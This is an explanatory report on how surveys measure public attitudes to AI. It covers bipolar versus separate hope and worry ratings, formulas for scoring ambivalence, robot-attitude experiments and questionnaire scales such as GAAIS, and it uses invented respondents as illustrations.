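# Measuring mixed feelings in surveys of attitudes to AI

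## What an attitude question about AI can and cannot record

Polling firms, governments, universities and AI companies regularly ask the public how they feel about artificial intelligence. Most readers see the results as a few percentages, showing how many people are concerned, excited or somewhere in between. Many people are both hopeful and worried about AI, and whether a survey records this depends on how the researchers ask. Some ask for one overall verdict, while others ask about the good and bad sides in two separate questions, which takes longer and can produce different results for the same public.

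Denise, an invented survey respondent, processes insurance claims. She uses a chatbot every day, expects AI to help doctors cure diseases, and fears losing her job to it. All three are common in the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that 24% of adults use chatbots daily. Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. About 48% ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 64% were at least somewhat worried about job loss.

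Suppose a pollster asks Denise whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes her feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. This question is from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). None of the three answers suits her well. If she says "more concerned", the survey doesn't record her hopes. "Equally concerned and excited" is closer to the truth, but someone who hardly cares about AI may also choose it because no other answer fits better. The question is also about AI in *daily life*, so she may not think of cures for diseases when she answers.

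### The vocabulary

Psychologists use *attitude* to mean all of a person's evaluations of one object of thought, including beliefs, feelings and inclinations to act, according to Stapels and Eyssel (2021) in *Let’s not be indifferent about robots*. Survey researchers mostly ask about beliefs. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of published surveys and found that 88% of the questions concerned knowledge and beliefs, while only 4% concerned emotions. "Do the benefits of AI outweigh the risks?" is a question about beliefs, while "Are you more concerned or more excited?" is a question about feelings. A person could reasonably give a positive answer to one and a negative answer to the other.

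A *bipolar question* has answers that lie on one line from negative to positive, so that more of one means less of the other. In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed placing people along a line from those most strongly against something to those most strongly in favour, with a neutral zone in the middle that he took to represent indifference. He conceded that no single number could fully describe an attitude, but replied that no single number fully describes a table either, and people can still measure one if they specify whether they mean its height or its cost. This is still a good defence of the one-question poll, but it leaves open whether "concerned or excited" is one property, like height, or two properties placed on the same scale.

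The *middle answer* is any answer between the two sides, such as "equally concerned and excited" or "neither support nor oppose". Thurstone read the middle as indifference, and later researchers have challenged this part of his scheme most directly, because at least two states of mind can lead people to choose a middle answer. *Ambivalence* means holding favourable and unfavourable evaluations of the same thing at the same time, both of some strength. *Indifference* means having no strong evaluation in either direction. Stapels and Eyssel illustrate indifference with a stapler, which is useful but stirs no strong feelings in most people. In their pilot study, 39 participants rated words from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive), and "robot" averaged 4.03 while "stapler" averaged 4.10, though the participants probably did not feel the same about both.

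A "don't know" answer differs from indifference. Indifferent people have considered the matter, at least briefly, and feel little about it either way. People who don't know may have too little information to evaluate it at all, which Stapels and Eyssel call ambiguity.

Researchers who want to tell these states apart can use *separate ratings*, which measure the favourable and unfavourable sides in two questions, each with its own scale. *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database*, a paper about a collection of pictures for attitude research, describes the usual wording. Respondents rate how positive an object is regardless of its negative aspects, from "not positive at all" to "very positive", and then rate how negative it is regardless of its positive aspects. A *concern-only question*, by contrast, asks how worried people are without also asking how hopeful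 they are. For example, the polling firm YouGov has asked working Americans since January 2021 how worried they are that their work could be automated (charted by Our World in Data, 2026).

### Four respondents

Hope and worry about AI can each be high or low, which makes four combinations. Denise and three other invented people each rate both from 0 to 10.

| Respondent | Hope | Worry | Likely answer to the bipolar question | Likely answer to a concern-only question |
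| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denise | 8 | 8 | Equally concerned and excited | Very worried |
| Karl | 8 | 2 | More excited than concerned | Not very worried |
| Ruth | 2 | 8 | More concerned than excited | Very worried |
| Owen | 2 | 2 | Equally concerned and excited | Not very worried |

The bipolar question puts Denise, who is ambivalent, in the same group as Owen, who is indifferent. *Beyond the bipolar*, a paper on measuring satisfaction and dissatisfaction, warns that some respondents who pick the midpoint of such a scale say they actually had mixed feelings. The concern-only question separates Denise from Owen, but it groups Denise with Ruth, who sees little good in AI, and Owen with Karl, who is enthusiastic. Only the two ratings together separate all four people.

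The bipolar question also loses information in answers other than the middle one. A fifth person who rates hope at 6 and worry at 8 would be "more concerned than excited", like Ruth, despite being far more hopeful. So would someone who rates hope at 0 and worry at 2, though they are barely worried. The answer records which feeling is stronger, but not how strong either is. The share of people who are "more concerned" in a poll could therefore rise because worry grew, because hope shrank, or both.

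When a survey uses separate ratings, the researcher has to decide where "high" begins, and the number of people classified as ambivalent depends on that decision. If a 5 counts as high, a respondent who circled the middle of both scales without much thought is classified as ambivalent.

### Why two percentages are not enough

Pollsters usually publish a *topline*, the percentage of the whole sample that chose each answer to each question. Even a simple topline is easy to misread if part of it is left out. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a British survey by the Office for National Statistics in which 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% said the risks and benefits were equal. Someone who saw only the first two figures would correctly conclude that pessimists outnumber optimists by two to one, but would miss that the largest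 group was neither.

A topline also cannot reveal how answers to different questions go together in the same people. For this, researchers need a *cross-tabulation*, a table showing how the same people answered two questions. Anthropic's survey shows why. If 48% put curing diseases among their top hopes and 64% worry about job loss, how many Americans resemble Denise on both counts? The two shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% of the sample must hold both views. At most 48% can. Anything in between is consistent with the published percentages, and 12% and 48% would support very different accounts of public opinion. (Even the upper figure leaves out people who hope for cures but ranked three other hopes higher.)

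Anthropic did publish a cross-tabulation of another pair of answers, on AI use and worry about job loss. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% worry about job loss, compared with 70% of those who do not use AI at all. Many people therefore use AI daily and still worry about jobs.

The polling company Ipsos surveys attitudes to AI in 32 countries. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that about as many people say AI makes them excited as say it makes them nervous, and that in many cases the same people feel both. The second statement does not follow from the first, because similar totals could come from a population in which everyone has mixed feelings or from one split evenly between people who are only excited and people who are only nervous.

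### What lies behind a mixed answer

Even when respondents sincerely choose the middle answer, it can be unclear what they mean by it. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that a majority of Americans call AI's impact on society today mixed, and interprets this as recognition that AI has both upsides and downsides. That is a natural reading, but respondents could answer "mixed" for at least three different reasons.

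The same person can have conflicting feelings about AI. In December 2025 Anthropic invited Claude users to be interviewed by the chatbot, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* concludes that hope and alarm mostly coexisted within individuals rather than dividing people into camps. An Israeli lawyer, for example, saved time by using AI to review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them unaided. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times more likely to fear becoming dependent on it. The link between a hope and its corresponding fear was weakest for economic concerns, with a correlation of 0.16 against an average of 0.25 across the five pairs Anthropic examined. The participants were all active users of one product. The interviewer also asked first for a hopeful vision and then for developments that would run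 against it, which invites people to name both sides. Anthropic acknowledges this, but points out that the interview format alone would not explain why the link is so much stronger for some pairs than for others.

Another source is that people have different views of different uses. As Dreksler and colleagues put it, "AI is not just one thing". The term covers chatbots, facial recognition, self-driving cars and much else. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of US adults say chatbots help their productivity and only 5% say chatbots hurt it, yet 71% expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Someone who holds both views need not feel torn, any more than a person who likes trains and dislikes motorways is torn about transport. Denise is a borderline case because she is hopeful about AI in medicine but worried about it in office work. Whether she is ambivalent about AI depends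 on whether she thinks of it as a single thing, which a general question requires her to do.

People may also say that AI could turn out well or badly, which differs from expecting equal amounts of good and harm. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 1,501 Americans that offered both answers. Forty percent said it depends, and 13% said AI would be equally good and bad. If a poll offered only one middle answer, many people from both groups would presumably choose it.

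Finally, a respondent may have no opinion and choose the middle because it commits them to nothing. Pollsters can reduce this by offering a "not sure" option. When Gottfried and colleagues asked about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, 31% chose "equally positive and negative" and 13% chose "not sure". For the impact on respondents personally, 27% and 19% chose these answers. Pew's question about concern and excitement has no "not sure" option, and in June 2026 only 1% of respondents left it unanswered. In the same survey, 14% chose "not sure" on a question about AI and jobs. That 14% can't simply be subtracted from the middle answer on concern and excitement, because predicting the job market 20 years ahead is harder than reporting a feeling. Still, some of the people who said "equally" probably had no opinion.

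### How AI came to be polled

Some of the earliest systematic work on hopes and fears about AI used newspapers instead of survey respondents. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) extracted more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots from 30 years of the *New York Times*, up to 2016. They paid three online workers to rate each paragraph on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic and to tick the specific hopes and concerns it contained, such as better healthcare or loss of control. The study thus had both a bipolar measure and a separate count of hopes and concerns. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period, but the share of AI articles that raised loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, and hopes for healthcare grew as well. Newspaper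 articles are a poor substitute for asking people, but in this study the overall balance did not show that hopes and concerns had both grown.

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published one of the first large academic surveys of Americans' views on AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI's chapter *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% neither supported nor opposed it and 10% did not know. The survey improved on many later polls by separating people without an opinion from those in the middle. However, it described the 28% as neutral, which a support-or-oppose question cannot establish.

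Pollsters then began asking the same questions regularly. Pew first asked about concern and excitement in November 2021. Ipsos has run its international survey every year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and by 2025 it covered 30 countries and 23,216 adults. Repeating a question lets pollsters follow trends, but it also discourages them from changing the wording, because that would break the series. Many of the surveys rely on a single general question, and as of January 2025 Dreksler and colleagues knew of no study that had systematically compared these general questions to see whether they produce different answers.

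There is considerable evidence that attitudes to AI have more than one dimension. *Conditional Values* (2026), a comparative study of what these attitudes rest on, describes this as an increasingly common finding. This does not mean that every poll needs two scales. A second question takes up respondents' time and space in the questionnaire, and a government that only wants to know which way the public leans may learn enough from the first. The second question is worth asking if the middle group contains many people with strong mixed feelings as well as many with little feeling either way, and if the two groups behave differently, for instance in what they use or which laws they support. It may also matter where worry and hope rise together, since a scale that records only the balance between them would show no change. Researchers therefore need evidence on when a second scale changes the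 conclusion.

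## Theory and laboratory tests of ambivalence

Thurstone's line from "against" to "in favour" has no place for someone like Denise, who has strong feelings on both sides. Researchers often measured attitudes by asking people to place an object somewhere between two opposite adjectives, such as "good" and "bad". To allow for mixed feelings, the psychologist K. J. Kaplan proposed in 1972 splitting this kind of scale at its midpoint into two separate ratings.

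Many psychologists who study ambivalence still measure it this way. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people really hold two evaluations or only appear to because someone asked them twice.

### The case for two scales

In the best-known theory for separating positive from negative evaluations, Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson (1997) argue that people assess the good and the bad in a thing through two distinguishable motivational systems (*Beyond Bipolar Conceptualizations and Measures*). In their account, an attitude is a point on a surface with one axis for positive evaluation and one for negative. Indifference is in one corner and ambivalence is in the opposite corner.

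The two systems also respond differently to information. When people have little information, they lean slightly positive, which the theory calls a positivity offset. As they learn more, bad news affects them more than equally strong good news, which is the negativity bias. If each system responds in its own way, researchers can't recover either response from a single score for the balance between them.

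The theory does not require the two sides to always move separately. As early as 1994, Cacioppo and Berntson wrote that the useful question is when they do. Suppose Denise reads that a chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice. Her worry may rise and her hope fall, and a bipolar question records that change well. If she reads instead that a new model is far more capable than the last, her worry and her hope may both rise.

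Cacioppo and his co-authors (1997) concede that positive and negative evaluations tend to collapse towards a single dimension when people deliberate about their beliefs or use them to guide behaviour. Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson (1999) explain that physical limits push behaviour towards either approach or withdrawal, while the underlying mechanisms face no such limit. For example, a person with mixed feelings about a chatbot still either opens it or doesn't. A pollster who wants to predict a yes-or-no vote on an AI law could therefore reasonably prefer a question that resembles the vote.

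### Turning two ratings into one score

With two ratings in hand, researchers usually combine them into a score for *potential ambivalence*, meaning ambivalence that the researcher calculates and that the respondent may or may not notice. Call the positive rating P and the negative rating N. Kaplan took the total of the two and subtracted the gap between them:

(P + N) − |P − N|

Priester and Petty (1996) point out in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence* that the larger rating always cancels out, so the index depends only on the smaller one. If P is 7 and N is 6, the total is 13 and the gap is 1, so the index is 12, which is twice the smaller rating.

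Thompson, Zanna and Griffin proposed an alternative in 1995. They held that ambivalence needs two things, similarity between the two sides and intensity. Their index takes the average of the ratings, for intensity, and subtracts the gap, for lack of similarity:

(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

On scales from 1 to 9, it runs from −3 to 9. Four pairs of ratings show how the two indices behave.

| Positive, negative | Kaplan | Thompson, Zanna and Griffin | What the ratings suggest |
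| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7, 6 | 12 | 5.5 | Fairly strong on both sides and almost balanced, so ambivalent |
| 5, 5 | 10 | 5 | Exactly balanced, but only moderate on each side |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | The lowest answer to both, so indifferent |
| 9, 1 | 2 | −3 | As one-sided as the scales allow |

Kaplan's index gives the indifferent person and the enthusiast the same score because neither has opposing feelings. The later index separates them because the enthusiast's two ratings are so far apart. But someone who answers 7 and 3 also scores 1 on the later index, the same as the indifferent person, despite having much stronger feelings. Researchers therefore can't identify indifferent people by a low score alone and have to check the two ratings.

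The second row of the table is the most troublesome for surveys. Someone with no real opinion who circles 5, the middle of both scales, scores only half a point less than someone with well-developed hopes and worries who answers 7 and 6. No formula can fix this, because the problem is what the respondent meant by 5.

Psychologists have suggested several other formulas, and the choice of formula sometimes determines the result. Priester and Petty imagine two objects, one with ratings of 5 and 2 and the other with ratings of 2 and 2. Kaplan's index gives them equal scores. The Thompson-Zanna-Griffin index makes the second object more ambivalent (2 against 0.5). Multiplying the ratings, as some studies of racial attitudes did, makes the first more ambivalent (10 against 4). A researcher who predicted that people react more slowly to ambivalent objects, and who was free to choose any formula,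 could find support in almost any pattern of reaction times.

The choice of ambivalence formula matters mostly for close comparisons. Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, collected 46 correlations between formulas from three earlier papers and found a median of 0.85, where 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step. He also tested six formulas by giving 100 German students four adjectives describing an imaginary fellow student, of which zero to four were negative. Every formula produced its highest average when the list was evenly split, but most distinguished poorly between an even split and a three-to-one split.

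### Why people with mixed views do not always feel torn

*Felt ambivalence* is the conflict or mixed feelings that respondents themselves report. Priester and Petty asked people how conflicted, how mixed and how indecisive their reactions were, and many later studies have adapted these three questions. Felt ambivalence correlates only moderately with ambivalence calculated from the two ratings. Thompson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40. Priester and Petty asked 323 students about topics including legalised abortion, a hamburger chain, wall paint and their own mothers, and found correlations of between 0.36 and 0.44 for the existing formulas. Riketta found somewhat higher correlations among students, from 0.45 to 0.62.

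Part of the gap between potential and felt ambivalence arises because conflicting views cause discomfort only when both are in mind. Newby-Clark, McGregor and Zanna tested this in *Thinking and Caring About Cognitive Inconsistency* (2002). They telephoned 198 Canadian students, asked for separate positive and negative ratings of capital punishment and abortion, and timed the answers. Potential and felt ambivalence correlated at only 0.18 for capital punishment and 0.39 for abortion. The link was much stronger among students who could give both ratings quickly, and for capital punishment it disappeared among those who could not. In a further study, participants expressed their views repeatedly, which brought both sides to mind more easily. This also strengthened the link, most of all among people who say they like to be consistent.

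The formulas also assume the wrong shape for the relationship between conflicting reactions and felt ambivalence. Priester and Petty found that the first few reactions on the weaker side raise felt ambivalence the most, and each further one adds less. The strength of the dominant side matters only when there is almost nothing on the other. They confirmed this in two experiments with 151 students, who read descriptions of imaginary people with varying numbers of good and bad traits. Because the researchers controlled the descriptions, they could conclude that the mixture of traits caused the mixed feelings.

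From these results they built a formula in which C is the smaller rating and D the larger, each with 1 added:

5 × C^0.4 − D^(1/C)

If someone's hope for AI is 8 out of 10 and their worry is 4, adding 1 to each gives D = 9 and C = 5, and the formula gives an ambivalence score of about 8.0. If their hope is only 5, the score barely changes, to 8.1. When worry is 0, the score is −4 with hope at 8 but −1 with hope at 5, so the strength of hope makes a clear difference. If attitudes to AI work this way, a moderate worry is enough to make an enthusiast feel torn, and further enthusiasm does little to reduce that feeling.

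People can feel ambivalent even without conflicting reactions to an object. Priester and Petty suggest that someone who knows only one good thing about it may suspect there are bad things they haven't heard about. A person who has read one favorable article about AI could plausibly feel this way. In such cases felt ambivalence is partly uncertainty, which the two ratings will not capture.

### Robots and staplers

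Stapels and Eyssel applied these methods to robots. Their pilot study had given them two words, "robot" and "stapler", that people rated about the same on a bipolar question. For the main experiment, they recruited 50 people on the campus of Bielefeld University in Germany and excluded five who failed an attention check. Of the remaining 45 participants, 42 were students and 35 were women.

Each participant rated both robots and staplers. They first rated each overall from negative to positive, and gave a rating from "boring" to "exciting" that Stapels and Eyssel used as a measure of arousal. They then answered questions about felt ambivalence and gave separate positive and negative ratings, from which the researchers calculated potential ambivalence with the Thompson-Zanna-Griffin index.

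| Average | Robots | Staplers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall verdict (1 to 9) | 5.89 | 5.80 |
| Potential ambivalence (index) | 4.31 | 2.34 |
| Felt ambivalence (1 to 9) | 5.70 | 2.99 |
| Arousal (1 to 9) | 6.24 | 3.53 |

Stapels and Eyssel tested directly whether the average overall verdicts on robots and staplers were close, and ruled out a difference as large as one point. Robots and staplers differed widely on everything else. The gap in felt ambivalence was 1.41 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The gap in potential ambivalence was 0.50 standard deviations, which they also call large, though it is medium by the usual convention.

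The researchers calculated potential ambivalence for each person before averaging, and a person who is only a fan or only an opponent gets a low score. The result therefore can't be explained by fans and opponents cancelling each other out, which can also produce an average near the middle.

There are other reasons for caution. Both overall verdicts were above the scale's midpoint of 5, so the students were mildly positive about robots and staplers rather than neutral. The arousal result is weak evidence of inner conflict, since somebody with no mixed feelings could still find a robot more exciting than a stapler. The students also reported how torn they felt about staplers immediately before or after answering the same question about robots, and this contrast may explain some of the very large gap in felt ambivalence. The separate ratings are less exposed to this effect, and they show a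 smaller gap.

An earlier experiment makes it less likely that the result depends on one peculiar pair of words. Stapels and Eyssel report that Schneider and colleagues (2016) took 29 pictures that people rate as neutral on a bipolar scale from a standard emotion-research collection. The pictures differed widely in how much ambivalence they provoked, and those that provoked more also produced more arousal.

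### Later experiments with robots

A more autonomous robot might provoke more ambivalence, because it can do more for its owner but is harder to control. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, tested this with 163 German students. Each read about a household robot called VIVA. In one version, VIVA acts on command and plays music when its owner asks. In the other, it moves around on its own and suggests music without being asked. Participants then listed their positive and negative thoughts about having VIVA at home.

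The prediction failed for potential ambivalence, which the researchers calculated from the number of thoughts on each side. It averaged 2.12 for the less autonomous robot and 2.02 for the more autonomous one. Felt ambivalence was slightly higher for the autonomous robot, at 4.27 against 3.96 on a seven-point scale, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how readily each participant takes to new technology. The experiment was not a strong test, because many students barely noticed the difference in autonomy. Those who read about the autonomous VIVA rated its autonomy at 4.55 out of 7, and the others rated it at 4.18. Stapels and Eyssel also acknowledge that counting thoughts is crude, because five strong hopes and five trivial complaints give the same score as five strong hopes and five serious fears.

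They nevertheless describe attitudes in both groups as highly ambivalent because average scores were above the lowest third of each scale. This standard is lenient, since an average just above the middle of the scale could equally well count as moderate. The paper also says the lowest third of a scale from 1 to 7 ends at 2.3, when it ends at 3, although the average of 4.11 is above both.

Stapels and Eyssel (2024), in *Torn Between Love and Hate*, then ran four experiments with 411 participants in total, adding measures that don't rely on self-report, including mouse tracking. Participants see "positive" and "negative" in different places on a screen and move the cursor to their answer. The cursor's path is fairly straight if only one answer attracts them, but bends towards the other answer if that attracts them too. In *The path of ambivalence* (2015), Schneider, van Harreveld and colleagues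 had used this method on a range of topics and found more bending for ambivalent ones.

The results for robots were mixed. Potential and felt ambivalence were consistently higher for robots than for things people see as clearly good or clearly bad, and people took longer to evaluate robots. Mouse paths bent more for some robot-related items but not for others. Earlier theory predicts that ambivalent people process information more systematically, but the researchers found no sign of this. Differences between individuals also seemed to matter little, which is hard to reconcile with the role of attitudes to technology in the VIVA experiment. *Ambivalence in attitudes towards robots* (Stapels, 2022), a dissertation covering five experiments and more than 600 participants, reports similar results. Self-reported ambivalence appeared consistently, signs of it in behaviour depended on the type of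 robot, and signs of it in thinking did not replicate.

A pollster interpreting a middle answer needs to distinguish ambivalence from indifference, but the 2024 study compared ambivalent attitudes with one-sided ones. In *Mix is different from nix*, Schneider and Mattes compared ambivalence with indifference, which earlier mouse-tracking studies had not settled, and they report that mouse tracking can distinguish them. Mouse tracking is hardly practical in a telephone poll, but researchers can use it to check the separate ratings against something other than another questionnaire.

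### Effects on decisions and behaviour

Pollsters have reason to distinguish ambivalent people from indifferent ones, because research on other topics suggests that the two groups go on to behave differently. According to Priester and Petty, earlier studies linked ambivalence to slower evaluations and to a weaker connection between people's attitudes and intentions. Stapels and Eyssel report from the literature that ambivalence also tends to make people put off decisions, pay selective attention to information and look to their peers for guidance.

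The VIVA experiment offers a small test in a domain closer to AI. Only 43 of the 163 students wanted to live with the robot, while 121 were willing to meet it in another study. Each extra point of felt ambivalence raised the odds of refusing to live with it by 45%, but had no clear effect on willingness to take part in the study. This fits the idea that mixed feelings hold people back when a commitment is large. However, felt ambivalence was the only predictor in the analysis, so students who felt torn may have just liked VIVA less, and an ordinary bipolar question might have predicted their refusals equally well.

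Better evidence would show that ambivalence explains something that the overall verdict does not. In *Robocalypse?*, Stapels and Eyssel cite a 2019 study of physicians' attitudes to AI by Maier, Jussupow and Heinzl, in which ambivalence helped to explain some of what people intended to do that one-sided attitudes did not.

Mixed feelings are not always a sign of weak attitudes. Stapels and Eyssel's first paper reports a 2019 meta-analysis by Wallace and colleagues, which found that ambivalence weakens the influence of attitudes on behaviour among people who think they know a lot about the subject, but that among those who think they know little, ambivalent attitudes predict behaviour as well as one-sided ones. If this carries over to AI, mixed feelings should make behaviour harder to predict from attitudes mainly among people who consider themselves well informed.

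### The case for a single dimension

Two critiques from research on mood challenge the idea that positive and negative evaluations are separate. Green, Goldman and Salovey (1993) argued that measurement error can hide a single dimension, and Russell and Carroll (1999) argued that the answer format can do the same. Both critiques addressed mostly correlational evidence. If good and bad feelings were true opposites, one might expect their correlation to be near −1, but studies often found it much closer to zero.

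Random measurement error, such as misreading a question, pulls any correlation towards zero. Habits of answering distort correlations more, because some people pick high numbers whatever the question is. Suppose hope and worry about AI are perfect opposites, and this one attitude accounts for half of the variation in the answers to each question, a habit of choosing high or low numbers for a quarter, and random error for the rest. The attitude contributes −0.5 to the correlation and the habit +0.25, so the researcher finds −0.25 and may conclude that hope and worry are nearly independent. Green and colleagues recommended asking about the same feeling in several formats, so that statistical methods can estimate the error and remove it.

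The answer format can weaken the correlation between positive and negative ratings even if everyone answers perfectly. If attitudes to AI lie on one line, in a bell curve around neutral, everyone on the favourable side answers "not at all" when asked how negative they are, however strongly they favour AI, and everyone on the unfavourable side does the same when asked how positive they are. The correlation between the two sets of answers is then about −0.47 instead of −1. A weak correlation between separate ratings is therefore poor evidence of two dimensions. Stapels and Eyssel mention a robot questionnaire in which positive and negative attitudes had a correlation of 0.01 among 1,000 Japanese respondents. That figure is harder to explain with one dimension, but it is also poor evidence of two, because a strong enough habit of choosing high numbers could produce it.

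The critiques apply less well to people who rate both sides high. In the imaginary population on a single line, nobody would do so, because everyone answers "not at all" to at least one question. Answering habits could produce some high pairs, but in the stapler experiment the same 45 people rated both objects on the same scales, so a general tendency to choose high numbers would have raised the scores for staplers too. The results of Riketta's experiment and of Priester and Petty's experiments are also hard to explain as error, because ambivalence rose when the researchers included more conflicting traits in the descriptions.

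The critics have a stronger case when the purpose is to learn which way people lean. Riketta subtracted each student's negative rating from the positive one and compared the result with a single bipolar question on how likeable the imaginary person was. The correlation was 0.82, so one question captured most of the information about the balance that the two ratings provided.

### From students to a national public

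Lavine, a political psychologist, notes that studies of public opinion usually record attitudes as summary statements ranging from "oppose" to "support", although people's opinions are often positive and negative at once. The laboratory work gives good reason to think that opinions about AI can be mixed in the same way. Even a modest number of people with strong mixed feelings makes a middle answer ambiguous, and researchers do not need a representative sample to find such people.

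Estimating how common mixed feelings are does require a representative sample. The robot experiments relied heavily on German students in their early twenties, who may be more or less conflicted than older people. Stapels and Eyssel report averages, and an average of 4.31 could come from a population in which nearly everyone is moderately ambivalent or from one in which half the people are very ambivalent and the rest are not. Their participants also judged robots, which few of them would have had at home, and the two 2021 papers were published before ChatGPT was released. Attitudes to a product that a quarter of American adults use every day may depend much more on experience than on films and guesswork. It isn't clear whether experience would settle people's feelings or give them more reasons on both sides.

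The survey setting also differs from the laboratory. A participant who has just listed the pros and cons of a household robot has both sides in mind, and Newby-Clark and colleagues found that this is when mixed views are most likely to feel like a conflict. Someone who answers a pollster between two other questions may think of only one side, and so may give a clearly positive or negative answer even though they would have given both sides high ratings. The middle answer may therefore miss some ambivalent people as well as include some indifferent ones. To count the ambivalent people, a researcher has to ask everyone in the sample, not only those who chose the middle answer, to rate the two sides separately.

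## Questionnaire scales and groupings of respondents

A misread word or a careless answer can easily distort a single rating of hope or worry. Psychologists therefore prefer scales made of several statements, such as "AI will improve my life" or "AI is dangerous". Respondents usually choose one of five levels of agreement with each statement, and the researcher averages or adds up the answers so that random errors tend to cancel out.

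Olpak (2026), in *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, searched a large database of journal articles and found 51 studies since 2022 that developed, translated or tested a scale of attitudes to AI. Journals published 42 of them in 2025 or the first half of 2026. The studies differ in how many dimensions they assign to these attitudes. Twenty-two used two dimensions, nine used one, and the other 20 used between three and six.

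The count can't settle the question, partly because seven of the nine one-dimensional studies concern the same four statements, in the original English or in translation. The two dimensions also aren't always hope and worry; in a medical scale Olpak mentions, they are clinical benefits and effects on operations and the workforce. The search covered only articles with "scale" or "instrument" in the title, and Olpak did not rate the quality of the studies.

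### How factor analysis works

Researchers usually use *factor analysis* to decide how many dimensions a scale has. The method starts from the correlations between answers. Suppose people who agree that AI will cure diseases tend to agree that it will save them time and to disagree that it is dangerous. A single hidden quantity, an overall attitude to AI, could explain all three answers. Statisticians call such a quantity a factor, and the strength of its link to a statement a loading. If the statements instead form two clusters that are only loosely related, two factors explain the answers better.

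In an exploratory analysis, researchers use the data to estimate the number of factors. In a confirmatory analysis, they propose a structure and check how well it reproduces the correlations. They often measure this fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), which has a maximum of 1. Researchers usually want at least 0.90, and many want 0.95. They also report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer statements meant to belong together. Researchers generally consider an alpha above 0.8 good.

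The number of factors depends on the mix of respondents, as the four invented respondents from the start of the report show. Karl is hopeful, Ruth is worried, Denise is both and Owen is neither. In a population of only Karls and Ruths, in equal numbers, a person's hope exactly predicts their worry, so the correlation is −1 and there is one factor. In a population with equal numbers of all four, the correlation is zero and there are two factors.

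The number of factors therefore describes a population, not how any one person thinks. If 45% of people were Karls, 45% Ruths, 5% Denises and 5% Owens, the correlation would be −0.8. A researcher could reasonably use one factor, although one person in 20 would be ambivalent. Factor analysis can show whether two scores are worth reporting, but not how many people have mixed feelings.

### Scales with two scores

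The best-known two-dimensional scale is the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, or GAAIS. In *Initial validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway (2020) ran an exploratory analysis and found two groups of statements, one about AI's usefulness and one about concerns. They confirmed this structure in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (2022). The scale has 12 positive statements and eight negative ones. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, which used the scale in an experiment on telling real faces from synthetic ones, gives "Artificially intelligent systems can help people feel happier" and "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" as examples. The original alphas were 0.88 for the positive half and 0.83 for the negative half.

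The Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale, or ATAI, is much shorter, with two statements about acceptance and three about fear. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* reports alphas of 0.65 and 0.66, which are low but unsurprising for so few statements. The wording is a bigger problem for measuring ambivalence. One statement is that AI will benefit humankind, and another is that AI will destroy it. Many people have both hopes and fears about AI, but few could agree with both statements without contradicting themselves.

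Researchers built a third scale, the *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, with a different method, Rasch analysis. They used the answers of 604 US adults to cut 96 candidate statements to eight positive and eight negative ones. Rasch analysis assumes that statements can be ordered by how favourable a person must be before agreeing with them. For example, almost anyone with a good opinion of AI might agree that it is sometimes useful, while only enthusiasts would agree that it will transform their lives. Researchers discard statements whose answers don't fit this order. The developers concluded that the positive and negative statements measure distinct constructs, not opposite ends of one dimension.

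The same division appears in the narrower field of military AI. In *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context*, Hadlington, Binder and colleagues (2023) asked 1,590 people about 29 statements and kept 15, which formed one factor for good outcomes and another for bad ones. They had expected two dimensions and had written roughly equal numbers of positive and negative statements, so the result is less surprising than it would have been if they had written the list without that expectation.

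The correlation between the two halves of the scale matters more than the number of factors. In *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Arees, Guntín and colleagues (2025) gave GAAIS to 644 people in Spain and found a correlation of −0.48 between positive attitudes and concerns. (They report 0.48 because they reversed the negative answers first.) People who saw more benefits tended to have fewer concerns, but each half accounted for only about 23% of the variation in the other. This estimate already allows for random error, so misread questions can't explain why it is so far from −1.

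Arees and colleagues also tested a single-factor model, which fitted very badly (CFI 0.63). A two-factor model fitted better, but still not well enough (0.85). Its fit became acceptable (0.93) only after the researchers dropped four weak statements and allowed for extra similarity within three pairs of statements. Two dimensions therefore describe the answers much better than one, but imperfectly. The participants were volunteers who came through social networks and passed the link on, and 65% had a university education.

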